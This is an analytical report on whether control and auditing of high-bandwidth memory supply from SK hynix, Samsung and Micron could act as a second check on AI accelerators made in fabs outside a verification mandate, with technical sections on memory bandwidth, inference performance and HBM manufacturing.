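# High-bandwidth memory supply as a second check on AI accelerators made outside certified chip factories

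## Chips that escape rules at the factory, and the memory they still need

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to do the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators, and data centres run them by the thousand. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor inside the package and supplies it with data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

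People who design international agreements on AI pay close attention to accelerators because a large training run needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. A government that controls accelerators therefore has some say over who can train a powerful model. One way to exercise that control is through foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry mandate is a rule that chip factories may make accelerators only with agreed verification features, meaning hardware that lets an outsider check where a chip is or what it computes. An uncertified fab is a factory that makes accelerator silicon outside the rule and its inspections. Its chips would lack these features but would still need memory, so control of memory could act as a backstop that stops or reveals what the mandate misses.

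### What a foundry mandate would put on the chip

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contains the proposal closest to a foundry mandate, a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards. Because the members, according to Belfield, make all of the latest chips, they could also require security hardware on every one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the same idea among possible controls on chip manufacturing, along with fab inspections.

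Belfield names several features. To verify location, a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip to another country. A networking limit caps how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer cannot wire them into a large training cluster. For remote enforcement, a small co-processor needs a newly signed certificate at intervals, and the chip slows down or stops without one. Multiparty control divides the power to approve a large training run among several parties, any of whom can withhold a signature.

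*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device, a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can access the data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If anyone tries to break in, a detection system wipes the secret keys, and the makers could set it to disable the chip permanently. The owner could prove that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train without showing anyone the model.

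Much of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and concludes that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature. The circuits need not take up much of a chip. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each across the chip, which is less than 1 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100. Time is a harder constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips in use to carry the mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved, and adds that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A control on memory does not depend on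 these features working, but if they failed, the mandate it backs up would be worth little.

### Why the mandate stops at the factory gate

On-chip safeguards have to be built in during manufacture. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-chip location checks work only if inspectors can be sure that new chips leave the production line with the right mechanism in place. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the oversight this would take: cameras and foreign staff on site, independent testing of each guarantee processor, and close examination of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and a cheat slips in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,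 or about 63 per cent. If inspectors never enter a fab, they sample none of its chips and have no chance of finding a compromised one this way, however many the fab makes.

Aarne and Petrie concede that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from leaving the features out. They propose registering fabs and chipmaking equipment and inspecting them at random, but this also works only where the government lets inspectors in.

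SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading foundry, is the current example. It makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for the Chinese technology company Huawei. In 2023 Huawei launched a 5G phone, the Mate60 Pro, with a processor made by SMIC. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, years of American controls had cut Huawei off from 5G technology before then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that many of the logic dies in Huawei's leading 2025 accelerator came from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all advanced logic. It expects the Ascend 950, Huawei's accelerator for 2026, to depend much more heavily on SMIC. The United States and its allies could write a mandate that binds TSMC, but they have no authority over SMIC.

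Given this example, Belfield's premise that members make all the latest chips holds only in a narrow sense. The 950 delivers roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. Belfield expected non-members to need years, if not decades, to become self-sufficient. A country can still train models on weaker chips if it has enough of them.

Which fabs remain uncertified also depends on which states sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement together, which would bring SMIC under it. It would also halt accelerator production at any facility that monitors could not track. The remaining uncertified fabs would then be secret or in states that had not joined. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026)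 judge that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. They expect that to change as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls.

### How an accelerator comes together

An accelerator is a package containing logic dies, stacks of HBM and an interposer. The logic dies do the calculation. The HBM stacks sit beside them, and each consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled on a base die that connects them to the logic. The logic dies and HBM stacks are mounted on the interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because the thousands of connections between memory and logic are too fine for a circuit board. Epoch AI explains that manufacturers can't make a single logic die larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several side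 by side. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

A foundry makes logic dies, while a memory company makes DRAM dies from separate wafers and stacks them. Advanced packaging then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer and closes the package. Another plant fits the finished accelerators into servers. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Huawei accelerator.

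The memory and the logic usually come from different companies and are joined only at packaging. A teardown of Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC beside memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Moving logic production to SMIC solves Huawei's logic supply problem, but the company still needs a source of memory. Memory is also expensive, at half the production cost of an AI chip according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

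### Denial and detection

A memory backstop can do two jobs. The first is denial, in which HBM companies refuse to sell to the uncertified maker, and to anyone who would pass stacks on to it, so its logic dies never become useful accelerators. This works without anyone entering the uncertified fab.

Inspectors can detect hidden accelerator production by looking for memory that is unaccounted for. Suppose, using invented figures, that memory companies ship a million stacks in a year. Certified packaging plants mount 900,000 of them and can show inspectors another 60,000 as scrap or stock. Somebody else has the remaining 40,000, enough for 5,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The inference is fairly strong because HBM has few other uses; Scher and colleagues list large HBM capacity among the features that distinguish AI chips from others, such as smartphone chips. It is weaker if plants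 can misreport scrap. Epoch AI assumed that one package in five fails when it estimated how much memory Huawei had used up. A packaging plant with losses that large could report good stacks as broken and sell them, unless inspectors counted the broken ones.

Whether detection or denial matters more depends on the fab. SMIC is known to make chips for Huawei, so detection would at most improve estimates of how many accelerators they produce, and denial would matter more. Detection matters more against a secret fab, because a supplier won't know to refuse a customer who buys through a respectable front company, and a gap in the memory accounts may be the first sign that the fab exists.

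### Yield, wafer starts and H100-equivalents

Estimates of how much an uncertified fab could produce, and how much memory it would need, depend partly on yield, the share of units started that work when finished. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to have one. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of dies work when each covers 137 mm², the size of a Huawei phone processor. A die of 800 mm² has 5.84 times the area, and 0.7 to the power of 5.84 is 0.12, so only 12 per cent work. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller dies alone would raise yield from about 18 to about 35 per cent.

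Suppose an uncertified fab starts processing 1,000 silicon wafers a month to make 400 mm² dies. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of them, and at a yield of 35 per cent, 49 work. With two dies to an accelerator, that is 24 accelerators per wafer and 24,000 a month, before any losses in packaging. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM, has places for four stacks, so the fab's customer would need 96,000 stacks to equip all 24,000. SMIC's real yield may be well above or below 35 per cent, and the number of stacks needed would rise or fall with it.

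An H100-equivalent expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of calculation, in a number format common in AI work, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.5 of an H100, and 10,000 of them make about 5,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, so the 950DT and another version of the chip, the 950PR, count the same. They have the same logic dies, but the 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR's moves 1.6.

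### What a memory backstop needs

HBM supply works as a second check only if accelerators need HBM. They mostly do, because a modern logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. But the need varies with the task. For example, Huawei aims its 950PR at the stage of inference that depends least on memory bandwidth.

The suppliers must also be few and bound by the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten name only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as producers, whereas Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. A small number helps only if the governments concerned hold every company to the rule, since one company willing to sell would defeat denial, and one that withheld its records would defeat detection. Some of the legal groundwork exists. The American rules of December 2024 restrict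 both HBM and equipment for making it, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

How small leakage must be depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An outsider could reach that threshold with about 32 Ascend 950DTs, which hold 128 stacks between them, and no audit of an industry that ships millions of stacks would detect 128 missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may begin to miss data centres below 10,000 H100-equivalents. To reach that size, the outsider would need about 20,000 accelerators and 80,000 stacks, and memory accounts have a fair chance of revealing a shortfall that large. The backstop is therefore a control on large hidden clusters, and other methods would have to find the small ones.

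The last condition is that outsiders can neither make HBM themselves nor do without it. The count of three producers is already slightly out of date, because two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, have begun to make HBM. Epoch AI expects their output to keep growing through 2030, but they still make too little to meet Huawei's needs. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* reports that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thinks memory limits Huawei's production more than logic does. But no foreign supplier can refuse or record a sale from CXMT to Huawei, so each increase in Chinese output weakens both denial and detection.

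## Why fast memory limits what an AI accelerator can do

AI Frontiers reports that every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but this does not show how much performance a chip would lose without it. A chip with slower memory loses little when processing a long prompt but much more when generating the answer.

### Where the bandwidth comes from

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that moves between memory and logic each second. HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection. Each stack has at least 1,024 data pins, and every pin carries its own stream of bits. Multiplying the number of pins by the speed of each gives bits per second, and dividing by eight turns bits into bytes:

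bandwidth (GB/s) = pins × speed per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

A stack of HBM3 has 1,024 pins that each run at up to 6.4 Gb/s, so it delivers at most 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s. HBM3E has the same number of pins and runs them at up to 9.6 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, so a stack delivers at most about 1,229 GB/s. HBM4 runs each pin at 8 Gb/s but has 2,048 pins, so a stack reaches 2,048 GB/s.

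The figures below come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), which uses a slightly higher top speed for HBM3E, 9.8 Gb/s. Capacity is in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 per cent larger than gigabytes.

| Generation | Year introduced | Pins | Top speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (GiB) | Nvidia accelerator (stacks) |
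|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | V100 (4) |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 (8) |

Volume production can start after the year of introduction. SK hynix made the first HBM chip in December 2013 and began high-volume production in 2015, according to AI Frontiers. HBM4 reached mass production faster, and Tom's Hardware reported at the start of September 2026 that all three big suppliers were mass producing it.

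The formula gives the maximum bandwidth, and accelerators often run below it. Five stacks of HBM3 could give the H100 about 4.1 TB/s, but Nvidia rates the chip at 3.35 TB/s, or about 5.2 Gb/s per pin.

Ordinary memory has a much narrower connection than HBM. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a module of DDR5, the standard memory of servers, moves 51 GB/s, while an HBM4 stack running at 6.4 Gb/s per pin moves 1,638 GB/s. Matching the stack would take 32 modules, which would draw about 384 watts, compared with 40 for the stack. An accelerator with eight stacks would need 256 modules. Room beside the logic die is scarce, so bandwidth per unit of area matters, and the American export rule of December 2024 uses that measure to define the memory it restricts.

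### The memory wall and the roofline rule

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined "memory wall" in 1994 (the date AI Frontiers gives) because processors were speeding up much faster than the memory that supplied them. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years of server hardware, peak arithmetic speed grew 3.0-fold every two years and DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Over the whole period, that is a 59,000-fold increase in arithmetic speed and a 110-fold increase in bandwidth. HBM has not closed the gap. Nvidia adopted it in 2016, yet between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of the company's chips rose 80-fold and their bandwidth only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that fetching data from DRAM also takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory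 on the logic die.

Engineers use the roofline rule to work out when the gap matters for a particular task. A chip can go no faster than its logic calculates, and no faster than its memory delivers data, so

speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

where operations per byte is the number of calculations the task does for each byte it fetches. Dividing peak arithmetic by bandwidth gives the chip's ridge point, the number of operations per byte at which the two limits meet. Below the ridge point memory sets the speed, and above it logic does. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its memory moves 3.35 trillion bytes, so its ridge point is about 590. In 16-bit arithmetic, which the chip does at half the rate, the ridge point is also half as high.

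Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT show the effect of memory bandwidth because they differ only in their memory. The 950DT has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and a ridge point of 250 operations per byte, while the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s and a ridge point of 625. A task with 700 operations per byte therefore runs at full speed on both. At 300 operations per byte, the 950DT still runs at full speed, but the 950PR reaches only 1.6 × 300 = 480 trillion operations a second, just under half its peak. At 2 operations per byte, the 950DT reaches 8 trillion operations a second and the 950PR reaches 3.2 trillion, so more than 99 per cent of the logic in both is idle.

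### Which limit binds training, prefill and decode

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. A trained model runs in two phases. It processes the prompt in prefill and generates the answer in decode.

Training processes long stretches of text at once, so the chip uses each weight it fetches on thousands of tokens before fetching it again. It therefore does many operations per byte, and the speed of its arithmetic limits training. Ma and Patterson call prefill similar to training for this reason. This argument rests on how the calculation is arranged, not on measurements of training runs. If it is right, denying a chipmaker HBM would slow a model's initial training on text less than it would slow the model's use.

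Epoch AI points out that when tens of thousands of chips train one model, their logic also sits idle while data travels between chips, and faster memory does little to shorten that wait. But training now often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the results. Writing the attempts is decode, so memory limits that part of training.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled an H100 while it ran four open models. During the main matrix multiplications, the chip's circuits were busy an average of 92 per cent of the time in prefill and 9 per cent in decode. *SPAD* (2025) found by simulation that cutting an H100's bandwidth by 40 per cent, to 2 TB/s, made prefill only 17 per cent slower. This is why some designers are willing to build prefill chips around slower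 memory.

Prefill does not always suit such chips, though. In a long chat, the system has usually stored its results for the earlier messages, so it processes only the newest words. When Siavashi and colleagues reproduced this with a single short prompt, the matrix circuits were busy only 8 to 11 per cent of the time, much as in decode. *FengHuang* (2025) adds that newer models use only part of their weights for each token, which also pushes prefill towards the memory limit.

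In decode, the model has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. For every token, the chip reads the weights again, along with the key-value cache (KV cache), a store of intermediate results for the text so far. It does about two operations on each weight, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes up one byte, decode for a single user involves about two operations per byte, far below the ridge point of any accelerator that uses HBM. *FengHuang* calculates that Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, needs about 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill.

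Slow memory explains only part of the idle time that Siavashi and colleagues measured in decode. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and with few users decode fills only a small part of each block, so some of the logic would sit idle even with faster memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) separates these two causes better. On Nvidia's H200, lowering the clock speed of the logic slows prefill, but in decode memory limits the main matrix operations at any clock speed.

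Decode also takes up most of the hardware in at least one large service. When the Chinese company DeepSeek deployed its V3 model, it gave decode ten times as many servers as prefill, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models increase decode's share because they write out long chains of thought before they answer.

### Two chips with the same logic

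A chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for one user reads 70 GB for every token. The 950DT, at 4,000 GB/s, can therefore generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens a second, and the 950PR, at 1,600 GB/s, at most 23. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which either chip could finish in 0.14 milliseconds, fast enough for about 7,000 tokens a second. The 950DT's memory lets it generate tokens two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, a difference that a count in H100-equivalents does not reflect.

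The KV cache slows both chips in the example. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the minimum time per token as the combined size of the weights and cache divided by memory bandwidth. With a 10 GB cache, the chips' maximum speeds drop to 50 and 20 tokens a second.

Real chips run slower than these ceilings, and the gap is wider for chips with faster memory. Chen ran a model with 7 billion weights on several Nvidia chips, for one user at a time. The L4, with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81 per cent of its ceiling. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27 per cent of its ceiling, so it was only about four times as fast. The H100 lost some of its time waiting for the processor that issues its instructions. When Chen recorded the instructions once and replayed them, the H100 sped up by 26 per cent and the L4 by 3 per cent. This delay should matter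 less for a model as large as the one in the example, because reading the weights for each token takes longer. Still, 2.5 is probably an upper estimate of the real difference in speed between the two Huawei chips for a single user.

A chip with weaker logic can also generate text faster if it has more memory bandwidth. Nvidia made the H20 for export to China, with 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic but more bandwidth, 4 TB/s. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates the H20's ridge point as 74. In the 70 GB example, the H20 could generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48, though the H100 would be several times faster in prefill. An agreement that counted only H100-equivalents would count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, greatly understating how much text a cluster of H20s could produce.

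### Batching, mixture-of-experts models and quantisation

Operators usually batch requests from many users, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Each user has a separate KV cache, however, which the chip must also read. Suppose that 16 users share the model in the example and each has a 2 GB cache (an invented figure). The chip then reads 70 + 32 = 102 GB per step and writes 16 tokens. The 950DT produces about 630 tokens a second in total, 11 times its output for one user, and the 950PR produces about 250. The 950DT is still two and a half times as fast, and its logic is busy only about 9 per cent of the time.

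Serving more users at once would use more of the chip's logic, but memory fills up first. Ignoring caches, the 950DT would need 125 users to reach its ridge point, since each adds two operations per byte. Its 144 GB of memory has room for only 37 users' caches after loading 70 GB of weights. Research on real systems finds the same pattern. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) tested the common assumption that arithmetic becomes the limit with large batches and found that memory bandwidth remained the main bottleneck. *SLIM* (2026) traces this to the KV cache, which takes up more of the bandwidth as batches grow or conversations lengthen. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found a few exceptions in their model of inference, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short conversations.

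DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its weights are divided into groups called experts and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion per token. Serving a single user therefore takes far less bandwidth than the model's size suggests. Batching brings less benefit, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Liu gives the share of experts that a batch of B users touches as 1 − (1 − k/E)^B, where E is the number of experts in a layer and k is the number used per token. With 256 experts and 8 per token, one user touches 3 per cent of them, 16 users touch 40 per cent and 64 users touch 87 per cent. As the batch grows, the chip soon reads nearly all the weights, but each expert serves only a few tokens.

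Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that with half-byte weights, an H100 needs about 148 users to keep its logic busy on an ordinary model and about 4,700 on DeepSeek-R1. A server with eight H100s has room for the caches of only about 2,200 long conversations. Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip that uses ordinary memory, but these figures follow from published specifications. They also report that DeepSeek spread its experts over 144 chips and used 20 to 25 per cent of their peak arithmetic capacity, compared with about 0.6 per cent on a single eight-chip server. The operator of a large cluster can therefore make up for some of the bandwidth shortage if it has thousands of requests to run at once.

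Quantisation means storing the weights in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Going from eight bits to four halves the data read per token in the single-user example to 35 GB, which raises the ceilings to 114 tokens a second for the 950DT and 46 for the 950PR. The 950PR with 4-bit weights comes close to the 950DT with 8-bit weights, so a maker cut off from HBM could recover much of the lost speed in software. But the owner of the faster chip can quantise too, which restores the gap. Going from 16 bits to four should make decode four times as fast, but Chen measured speed-ups of 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times with three software packages on the L4.

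### Capacity

The weights and caches must also fit in memory. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 405B, a large open model from the American company Meta, needs 881 GB of memory, including 504 GB for caches, to serve 32 users whose conversations run to about 64,000 tokens each. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the operator needs at least 12 of them, whatever speed the users want. Spreading a model over more chips to make it fit adds delays, because the chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. *FLINT* (2026) finds that in mixture-of-experts models much of the waiting comes from some chips receiving more work than others.

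How the software divides the model also affects how many users fit in memory. Liu considers a DeepSeek-style model with 671 billion weights running on 16 H20s. One common layout puts a full copy of the caches on every chip and runs out of memory at about 70 users, while a layout that divides the users among the chips has room for about 644. Liu calculated these numbers and has not yet tested them on hardware.

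Slower memory can still provide capacity. The 950PR, whose memory Epoch AI believes is closer to the LPDDR used in phones than to HBM, holds 128 GB. The 910C holds the same amount in HBM and has twice the bandwidth. A maker without HBM can therefore still build accelerators that hold large models, but the main drawback is that those models generate text more slowly.

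## How high-bandwidth memory is made and who could withhold it

An accelerator maker outside the foundry mandate needs a supplier of HBM to make chips that generate text quickly. How memory companies make and sell HBM affects how easily they could refuse such a customer and what records an inspector could check.

### From wafer to tested stack

Unlike ordinary DRAM wafers, HBM wafers have through-silicon vias, vertical copper wires that run through each die and connect it to the ones above and below. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix etches holes into the silicon, fills them with copper, adds the wiring layers, grinds the wafer thin, finishes its back and cuts it into dies. An HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 of these vias and 16,148 tiny solder bumps on its base, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

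An inspector would do better to count wafers at the via-etching step, which most ordinary memory skips, because the wafers needed for a large cluster would barely show in a manufacturer's total output. An HBM4 stack covers 12.8 by 11 mm, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 445 dies of that size, enough for 37 stacks of 12. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts SK hynix's HBM3E yield at about 70 per cent, and at that rate one wafer gives 26 working stacks. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from Ascend 950DTs needs 80,000 stacks, or about 3,100 wafers. Samsung produces 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), so 3,100 wafers would be less than half a per cent of one month's output.

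Thinning the dies lets a manufacturer fit more of them into a stack of limited height. An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 microns tall, the thickness of a standard logic wafer, because a taller one would stick up above the processor beside it. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix mass-produces 12-layer stacks and has sent 16-layer ones to customers for approval. The dies in the 16-layer stacks are less than 50 microns thick.

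SK hynix stacks 12 DRAM dies on a base die, melts all the solder at once, and then fills the gaps with resin (Ohara 2026, *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか*). Samsung and Micron instead put a film between the dies and bond each layer with heat and pressure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. Melting all the solder at once is faster but works less well with warped dies. An inspector could use logs from the bonding machines to count stacks without relying on sales figures. At Samsung and Micron, where each layer is bonded separately, the inspector could roughly check those logs against the hours the machines ran.

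SK hynix tests each finished stack before sending it for packaging, so that a faulty one does not waste an expensive interposer. At a 70 per cent yield, about 43 stacks fail for every 100 that pass. Inspectors would have to count the failed stacks, as they would at a packaging plant, to stop the company from recording working stacks as failures and selling them secretly.

### The serial number inside the stack

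Every stack also has an electronic ID. HBM standard 235A, from the memory industry's standards body JEDEC, requires a register that holds codes for the maker and the manufacturing site, the year and week of manufacture, and a serial number unique to the device. The serial number has 34 bits, enough for about 17 billion stacks. An engineer can read the register at any time through a test port without disturbing the data in memory. *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024) describes the same feature in generations up to HBM3.

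An inspector who seized an accelerator could therefore trace its memory to a factory and a week, and the supplier should be able to identify the customer from its shipping records. But the number in the register has no cryptographic protection, and if the inspector reads it through the logic die, a dishonest maker could have programmed that die to report a false one. The inspector might avoid this by using the test pins that the standard requires to connect directly to the outside of the package, but would need the supplier's help because each memory company decides what those pins do.

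The last step is packaging, which TSMC does for Nvidia. Patel points out that a fault in the HBM makes the whole chip useless, and that nobody can replace the HBM once it is in the package. A packaging plant's log of which stacks went into which accelerator should therefore stay accurate for the life of the device, unless someone removes the memory.

### Three suppliers

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 per cent of HBM wafer production. The table gives their market shares as measured by the research firm Counterpoint. The HBM columns come from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the last column comes from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

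| Supplier | HBM, second quarter 2025 | HBM, second quarter 2026 | All DRAM, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 64% | 50% | 29% |
| Samsung | 15% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 21% |

Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM in a year, mostly by taking share from SK hynix, so a single supplier could probably expand fast enough to serve a customer the others had refused.

SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, together hold about 83 per cent of the market, so South Korea's cooperation matters most. SK hynix began high-volume HBM production at Icheon, and Samsung makes HBM4 base dies at Pyeongtaek. Micron is based in Idaho but is expanding in Asia. *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* (Kim, 2026) reports that Micron expects a new plant at Tongluo in Taiwan to start shipping in mid-2027 and a packaging plant in Singapore to add HBM capacity in the first half of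 that year. Inspectors would need access in Taiwan and Singapore too. Samsung and SK hynix also run some of their biggest memory plants in China, so the Chinese government could put pressure on both companies if they cut off a Chinese customer.

### Qualification, contracts and the shortage

Large customers test a supplier's HBM before buying it in volume, a process called qualification. Nvidia first wanted 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, its 2026 accelerator, and later raised the target to 22 TB/s, according to Blocks and Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* (2026). With eight stacks, the higher target requires about 10.7 Gb/s per pin, compared with 8 Gb/s in the HBM4 standard. The suppliers had to test their memory at the higher speed, and Samsung had to adjust its design to get good yields. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all three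 suppliers had qualified.

Qualification makes it harder for a front company to buy HBM for a new accelerator, because the supplier's engineers would probably learn what the chip was. A buyer could avoid this by ordering a standard stack that other customers had already qualified and doing its own testing.

Memory makers commit much of their output to customers under long-term contracts before they produce it. Micron said in January that it had sold all the HBM4 it could make in 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that such contracts are becoming more common among large buyers. An inspector could use them to compare the volumes promised to each customer with the volumes shipped.

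Demand still exceeds supply. SK hynix said on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that some customers were changing their specifications to shorter stacks, so that the same number of dies makes more units. Micron's chief executive expects memory shortages to continue beyond 2027.

During the shortage, suppliers lose little revenue by refusing a customer because they can sell the same stacks to another. They could also require buyers to disclose where the memory will end up, and few buyers could refuse. Selling secretly to an uncertified maker would bring a supplier little extra profit unless that buyer paid far above the market price, which a government-backed buyer might do.

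Memory companies also have a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. They moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and the resulting shortage raised ordinary DRAM prices. In March 2026 S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected SK hynix's average price for ordinary DRAM to rise 265 per cent that year. Herald Business reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and TechInsights found HBM selling at close to the price of ordinary DRAM. If companies move capacity back, there will be less HBM for everyone, including the uncertified maker.

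Customers with more stacks than they need may be a weaker point in this check than the suppliers. A small chip designer could earn more by reselling its allocation than by building accelerators, and the original sale would look normal to the supplier. DRAM also has a history of booms and busts, and if the shortage ended, a supplier with idle production lines would lose revenue by refusing a customer. Penalties would have to be large to deter the three suppliers, which TechInsights expects to make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

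### Who makes the base die

Until recently, HBM contained nothing made by the foundries that a mandate would cover. Through HBM3E, memory companies made the base die with the same kind of process as the DRAM dies above it. HBM4 needs a base die with faster circuits. Of the two largest suppliers, SK hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, which makes them on a 12 nm process, and Samsung makes its own on its foundry business's 4 nm process, according to Park (2026), *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, HBM 두뇌 ‘베이스 다이’ 경쟁*. About half of Samsung's 4 nm capacity goes to this work, according to DonanımHaber's *Samsung'da HBM4 alarmı*.

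If TSMC and Samsung's foundry business were certified, the mandate would therefore cover part of every HBM4 stack that SK hynix and Samsung make. Micron's stacks would be covered only if a certified foundry made their base dies too. Each stack has exactly one base die, so SK hynix cannot ship more HBM4 stacks than the base dies TSMC has sold it. SK hynix could hide a stack only if TSMC also falsified its records. Samsung makes both the base dies and the memory dies itself, so its figures have no such independent check.

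Most HBM is still outside this control. SK hynix cites analysts who expect HBM3E to make up about two-thirds of HBM shipments in 2026, and HBM3E could serve an uncertified maker well. Four HBM3E stacks would give Huawei's 950DT more than the 4 TB/s it needs.

Foundries will probably play a larger part in making HBM because large customers want to design their own base dies. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD among the companies planning custom HBM. Hardwareluxx's *HBM4E und HBM5* (2026) reports that TSMC offers its 3 nm process for custom versions of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Designers could move the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes, from the logic die into a custom base die.

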